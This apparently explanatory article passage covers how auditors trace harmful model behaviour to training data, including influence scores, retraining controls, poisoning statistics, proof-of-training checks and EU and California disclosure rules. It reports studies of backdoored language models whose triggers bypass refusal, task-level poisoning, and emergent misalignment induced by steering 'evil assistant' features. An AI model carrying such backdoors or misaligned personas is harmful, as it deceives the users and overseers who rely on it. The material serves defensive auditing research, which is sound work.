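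BM25 found the "himself" pattern perfectly, probably because of how the test was designed. The two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so the difference between their scores depends almost entirely on that word, and Sindlinger and colleagues had identified the pattern by searching for such words. BM25 matched the best influence method on the "which" questions but did worse on the other patterns and on facts. In the "anymore" example, the sentences differ only in "not", which also appears in many sentences without the pattern.

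A high-scoring sentence that lacks the property may still have helped the model learn it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", since both require the pronoun to match "boy". The labels were also imperfect. When Sindlinger and colleagues checked 100 sentences by hand for the "which" pattern, only 62% of the sentences their filter selected had the pattern, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that had it.

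The results for facts are harder to interpret because removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model trained without those sentences got 261 facts wrong that the model trained on the full data got right, but it also got 158 right that the other model got wrong. Some of the 261 errors may therefore be due to chance or side effects of the filtering rather than the missing sentences. If so, a perfect attribution method wouldn't rank those sentences first for those facts.

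The influential sentences were still mostly related to the facts. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten named only one of the two entities and 19% named both, though even a sentence that names both may not state the relation between them. Overlapping with these groups, 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high scores to normalisation, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

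### What the contrast removes

Subtracting the score for an incorrect sentence from the score for the correct one removes whatever influence the two share. The scores below are invented examples for the query "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and the incorrect version "Warsaw is the capital of Hungary".

| Training sentence | Correct query | Incorrect query | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Madrid is the capital of Spain." | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
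| "Warsaw became Poland's capital." | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "Poland exports apples." | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The sentence about Madrid ranks first for the correct query because it has the same form. The contrast removes that sentence from the top, but the sentence about apples then ranks first, because the two queries differ only in the name of the country. A contrast isolates the difference between two texts, which may not be the fact that an auditor wants to trace.

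In the experiments, the contrast made little difference for facts, the "there" pattern or the "which" pattern. For the "himself" and "anymore" patterns, it found far more relevant sentences than the correct sentence did alone. An auditor could contrast a dangerous reply about the jack with a safe one, but there are many safe replies, and the choice of safe reply determines which differences remain.

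### Indirect evidence

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether influential sentences without a grammatical pattern really help a model learn it. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 patterns. For each pair of correct and incorrect sentences, they defined the margin as

$$m = \log p_\theta(x^+) - \log p_\theta(x^-)$$

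and used the loss $-\log \sigma(m)$ as the target, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The gradient of this loss gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(-m)$. That weight is 0.5 when the model has no preference and only 0.02 when $m = 4$, so the scores concentrate on pairs where the model's preference is weak or wrong.

The researchers ranked the training sentences with EK-FAC and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring ones that did not contain the pattern being tested, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained each model from the same starting values with the data in the same order. For all 15 patterns and five models, accuracy on new sentence pairs fell more than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less than removing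 those chosen by EK-FAC.

The effect was also specific. Removing the indirect evidence for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, deleted the same share of fine-tuning data and saw no reliable change in abstention. One possible reason for the difference is that Dai and colleagues' target closely matched the preference they later tested.

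Sentences containing the pattern made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences in the full ranking, and usually far less. Much of the remainder had a related structure. For example, one test pattern required "themselves" to agree with a plural subject that has a relative clause. The influential sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" shows the same agreement but has no relative clause. Whether it counts as indirect evidence depends on how narrowly the filter defines the pattern.

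Dai and colleagues didn't check by hand how many sentences containing the pattern their filters had missed. Some of the largest falls in accuracy were also on patterns that the models had barely learned. On two of these, accuracy was 55% and 31% from the start, while guessing would give 50%. Removing 60,000 sentences that did contain the pattern usually had a smaller effect, but they chose those sentences at random, so the comparison doesn't show that direct evidence matters less.

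### Tracing a persona to pretraining text

Traits such as malice are harder to trace than facts or grammar, because a text can convey a trait without making any specific claim. Wang and colleagues think that emergent misalignment draws on malicious characters the model learned to represent during pretraining. Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text from which a model could have learned such characters.

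Sparse autoencoders are networks that describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features out of many thousands. Strengthening some of these features made well-behaved models misaligned. In Gemma 3, strengthening a feature that activates on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant produced misaligned replies 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

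Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 such features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control and sarcastic opinion posts. These rankings use activations instead of influence scores, so they show which texts a feature responds to but not which texts created it.

They fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each feature, and 21 of the 23 features became more active. But when they turned the documents for three features into prompts and replies, keeping the human-written content, the models didn't become coherently misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned replies was 4.6%, in a model whose replies were incoherent 32% of the time.

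New prompts and replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate more, to 10.4%. Prompts and replies based on random documents raised it to 4.0%. Both the subject matter and the format or style of the machine-written text therefore contributed.

The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues took the documents from an open corpus made for OLMo 3. This corpus probably resembles the real data, since both rely heavily on web pages, but nobody outside the companies can check whether the models ever saw the villain descriptions that ranked highest. The results can therefore support a claim about the kind of text that may have shaped the persona, but not about any particular document. Testing that claim directly would require adding or removing such text during pretraining, and Vetter and colleagues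 didn't have the computing power to do this.

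## What must an audit show before it blames a training example?

An auditor who blames a training example claims that the model would behave better without it. An influence score only predicts this, and the prediction may turn out wrong when the model is retrained. An audit therefore has to measure the behaviour, retrain the model without the suspected data and rule out simpler explanations for any improvement. An auditor may not be able to do all of these checks, depending on what the company hands over.

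### Fixing the behaviour and the target in advance

The auditor of the car assistant first writes down what counts as dangerous advice, which questions to ask, how many replies to collect and how to grade them. This keeps the auditor from treating one alarming reply as a pattern, or from later choosing the questions that make the assistant look worst.

The choice of questions can change the measured rate. Paulo and colleagues found that their models gave misaligned replies more often to questions about safety and harm than to other questions. Slightly raising or lowering the grading threshold did not change the overall pattern. The number of questions affects how precise the rate is. A rate of 45% measured on 440 independent replies has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. But if the 440 replies are ten replies to each of 44 questions, they are probably not independent, because replies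 to the same question tend to be alike. If all ten replies to each question were identical, the standard error would be 7.5 points, the same as for 44 independent replies.

The auditor then chooses a target function and checks that it rises and falls with the behaviour rate. One way is to fine-tune several models on different mixtures of good and bad car advice and measure both quantities in each model. The good and bad advice share a subject and format, so a target that depends only on car vocabulary would barely change between mixtures. Without this check, the auditor could blame a car manual for the dangerous advice when the manual only made the model more likely to write "hydraulic jack".

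The auditor should commit to an attribution method, damping and normalisation before computing any scores. Otherwise, a ranking that depends on these settings could be mistaken for a fact about the data. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that an interested party can skew influence scores, so the auditor should recompute them on a model trained independently of that party.

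### Retraining with controls

The auditor next tests whether the predicted effect is real by removing the highest-scoring examples as a group, retraining the model and measuring again how often the harmful behaviour occurs. Removing one example at a time would rarely work, because variation between training runs would hide the effect of any single example.

A fall in the rate is not enough to blame the group. Suppose the auditor removes a fifth of the assistant's fine-tuning data in four different ways and trains twelve models each time. The invented results below are averages on questions not used in the scoring.

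| Data removed | Dangerous replies |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Random fifth | 29% |
| Fifth sharing most words with the dangerous replies | 28% |
| Fifth rated most harmful by a content classifier | 22% |
| Fifth with the highest influence scores | 21% |

Random removal shows how much of the improvement comes from training on less data. Here that accounts for at most one point, so the choice of examples mattered. The text-matching result shows that removing everything about jacks and cars would not have worked as well. But the classifier did almost as well as the influence scores. The auditor can conclude that the high-scoring group contributed to the dangerous advice, but not that influence scores found something an ordinary filter would have missed.

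Auditors should repeat the training runs so that they don't mistake a lucky result for a repair. If single runs vary by about 5 points, averaging 12 runs makes the 8-point advantage over random removal convincing, but not the 1-point advantage over the classifier. This audit needs 60 training runs, and each random-removal run should remove a different random selection of examples.

A weak classifier would make the influence scores look better than they are. Paulo and colleagues note that Wildguard's probabilities were not calibrated for ranking bad advice and that better measures of harmfulness may exist.

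The auditor must also distinguish data that is sufficient to cause a behaviour from data that is necessary for it. When Paulo and colleagues trained a model on only the most influential 1% of the bad advice, repeating those 59 examples to keep the number of training steps the same, most of the misalignment returned. But removing the most influential 20%, or 1,180 examples, lowered the misalignment rate by only about five percentage points. The 59 examples were therefore nearly sufficient to cause the misalignment, but not necessary for it.

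If removing the high-scoring examples has no clear effect, the auditor can rewrite their replies instead and compare the result with rewriting replies in random examples. An improvement shows that better replies in the high-scoring examples would help, but not that the original replies caused the harm.

Testing on new questions prevents the auditor from claiming a general repair when the model has improved only on the questions used for scoring. Paulo and colleagues scored with half of the questions and tested on all of them, which is only a partial check. Reporting results for the unused half alone would be stricter.

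### The arithmetic of rare poison

When poisoned examples are rare, even a fairly accurate detection method flags mostly clean ones. Suppose a training set of 1,000,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A method that catches 80% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones would flag 200 poisoned examples and about 50,000 clean ones.

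| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 49,988 | 50,188 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 949,762 | 949,812 |

Only 0.4% of the flagged examples are poisoned, so an auditor who accused the supplier of a flagged example without reading it would be wrong more than 99% of the time. The list is still useful for review, because someone who reads the flagged 5% of the data will see 80% of the poisoned examples. At a minute per example, that would take about 836 hours.

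Applying a second test with the same error rates would leave 160 poisoned examples and about 2,500 clean ones, raising the poisoned share to 6%. That assumes the two tests make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if, for example, both give high scores to long or repetitive texts. A single test that caught 80% of the poisoned examples would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.02% of the clean ones for half of the flagged examples to be poisoned. Hammoudeh and Lowd's procedure was about that accurate on film reviews, but poisoned examples were three times as common there.

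The company could also remove all 50,188 flagged examples and retrain. This would leave 50 poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100, so the removal might well eliminate the backdoor. If it did, the company would know that the backdoor depended on examples in the list, but not which 200 were responsible.

Before assigning blame, the auditor has to read the example, confirm that it contains the trigger or the unwanted behaviour, and trace how it entered the dataset. Even then, the supplier may have copied it unknowingly from a public website.

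### What each level of access allows

| Access | Available tests | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, code and checkpoints | Scores computed through the whole training run, retraining with controls | Removing this group lowers the behaviour rate |
| Training data and final weights | EK-FAC or TrackStar scores | These examples deserve review |
| Weights alone | Searches for triggers | These inputs produce the behaviour |
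| Outputs of the model and its base model | Comparison of replies | Fine-tuning introduced this content |

An auditor with the data and final weights may be able to retrain the model if the company also supplies its training settings and starting model. With only the weights, the auditor has no training examples to score, so they can show that the model behaves badly but cannot blame any particular text.

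### Checking the declared data

Full access is only useful if the data the company hands over is the data it used. *Proof of training steps* is a procedure for checking this, which Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, tested on four models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. At each step, the trainer reports the batch of examples, the settings and the resulting parameters. The auditor starts from the same checkpoint and repeats the step, but updates only the model's last layers to save computation. If $W_{\text{trainer}}$ and $W_{\text{auditor}}$ are the two versions of those layers, the auditor accepts the step when

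$$\lVert W_{\text{auditor}} - W_{\text{trainer}} \rVert_2 < \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ reflects the ordinary variation between honest runs.

For three of the models, checking the final layer alone revealed a dishonest report when about 10% of the batch was poisoned. For the fourth, the difference became clear only at 50%, though checking a few more layers made the test more sensitive. A check took as little as a third of the time needed for a training step.

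The auditor can also check steps at random. With batches of 16, one pass through 1,000,000 examples takes 62,500 steps. If the trainer secretly put one poisoned example into each of 250 batches, a random check of 1% of the steps would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of those batches. However, one example in 16 is about 6% of a batch, which is less than the smallest share that Seddik and colleagues tested.

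The procedure requires identical hardware and is poorly suited to LoRA, which usually leaves the final layer unchanged. It also verifies only that the company followed its declared recipe, so every step will pass if the declared data includes the forum post about jacks.

### Looking for backdoors without the training data

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested what an auditor can find from a model's weights alone. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their auditor knew which behaviour to look for but had no training data or clean version of the model.

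Hughes and colleagues' most successful method inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 model-attack combinations. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. An auditor would not know that position, and the trigger might not be on the list. Three other methods, which used gradients to construct a trigger, never recovered the planted one. They found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

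A token that produces the behaviour is not necessarily a planted trigger. In one model trained to misclassify harmful prompts as safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues reduced such false alarms with a second-derivative test. If $B$ measures how strongly the model's activations on an input $x$ point towards refusal or another behaviour, they compute

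$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},$$

which describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of the parameters on $B$. The largest singular value of $M$, a measure of its size, tends to drop when a trigger bypasses the model's usual refusal mechanism. Keeping only the candidates that reduced this value by at least 20% removed most of the false alarms and few of the planted triggers.

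Even a working trigger can mislead an auditor, because it may not appear in the poisoned training examples. Hughes and colleagues trained one model on poisoned prompts containing phrases referring to Joe Biden, and found that phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the behaviour, up to 97% of the time. An auditor who discovered the backdoor through Obama's name and searched the data for that name would find none of the poisoned examples. For most of the models, 10% of the training data was poisoned, 400 times the share in the rare-poison example, so these results provide little evidence about backdoors planted with very few examples.

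Some attacks have no trigger phrase and instead affect a whole task, such as writing verse. To search for these attacks, *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) measures how far a fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities differ from its base model's on 141 tasks and selects the three tasks with the largest differences. It then looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies to a task but in none of the base model's. In one poisoned model, "Guatemala" appeared in 87% of the verses.

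In tests by Sun and colleagues, the method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models. It did so in 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of replies. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had taught that model to repeat "make sure" when summarising dialogues. When the poisoned task was left off the list of tasks to test, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean, so a clean result applies only to the tasks the auditor tested.

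This search can provide a lead for an auditor who later gets the training data. In another model, poisoned to mention Central American countries in verse, the word "shiny" revealed the attack. It appeared in three of the ten poisoned training replies and in none of the 1,000 harmless examples. The method would be much less useful for the car assistant, which can give dangerous advice in many different words.

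### What developers must disclose

Neither European nor Californian law requires developers to publish the texts an auditor would need to compute influence scores. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage of training, list the main datasets, and name the 10% of scraped internet domains that supplied the most content. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains.

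Providers don't have to identify individual works or give the exact mix of sources. A small car forum might not be listed at all, and a listing would not show which posts the provider used. The European Commission recommends that, when someone with a legitimate interest asks, providers say whether they scraped an unlisted domain for training, but answering is voluntary. A company that modifies another provider's model enough to become a provider itself only has to describe the data used for the modification and name the original model.

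The duty has applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Providers of models released before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the AI Office does not check whether a company used a particular work.

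California has required a "high-level summary" of training datasets since January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected the data, and whether and why the developer cleaned it. The topics do not include a searchable list of individual works.

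Elon Musk's xAI is challenging the law, arguing that it violates free speech and threatens the company's trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, so the disclosure duty remained in effect.
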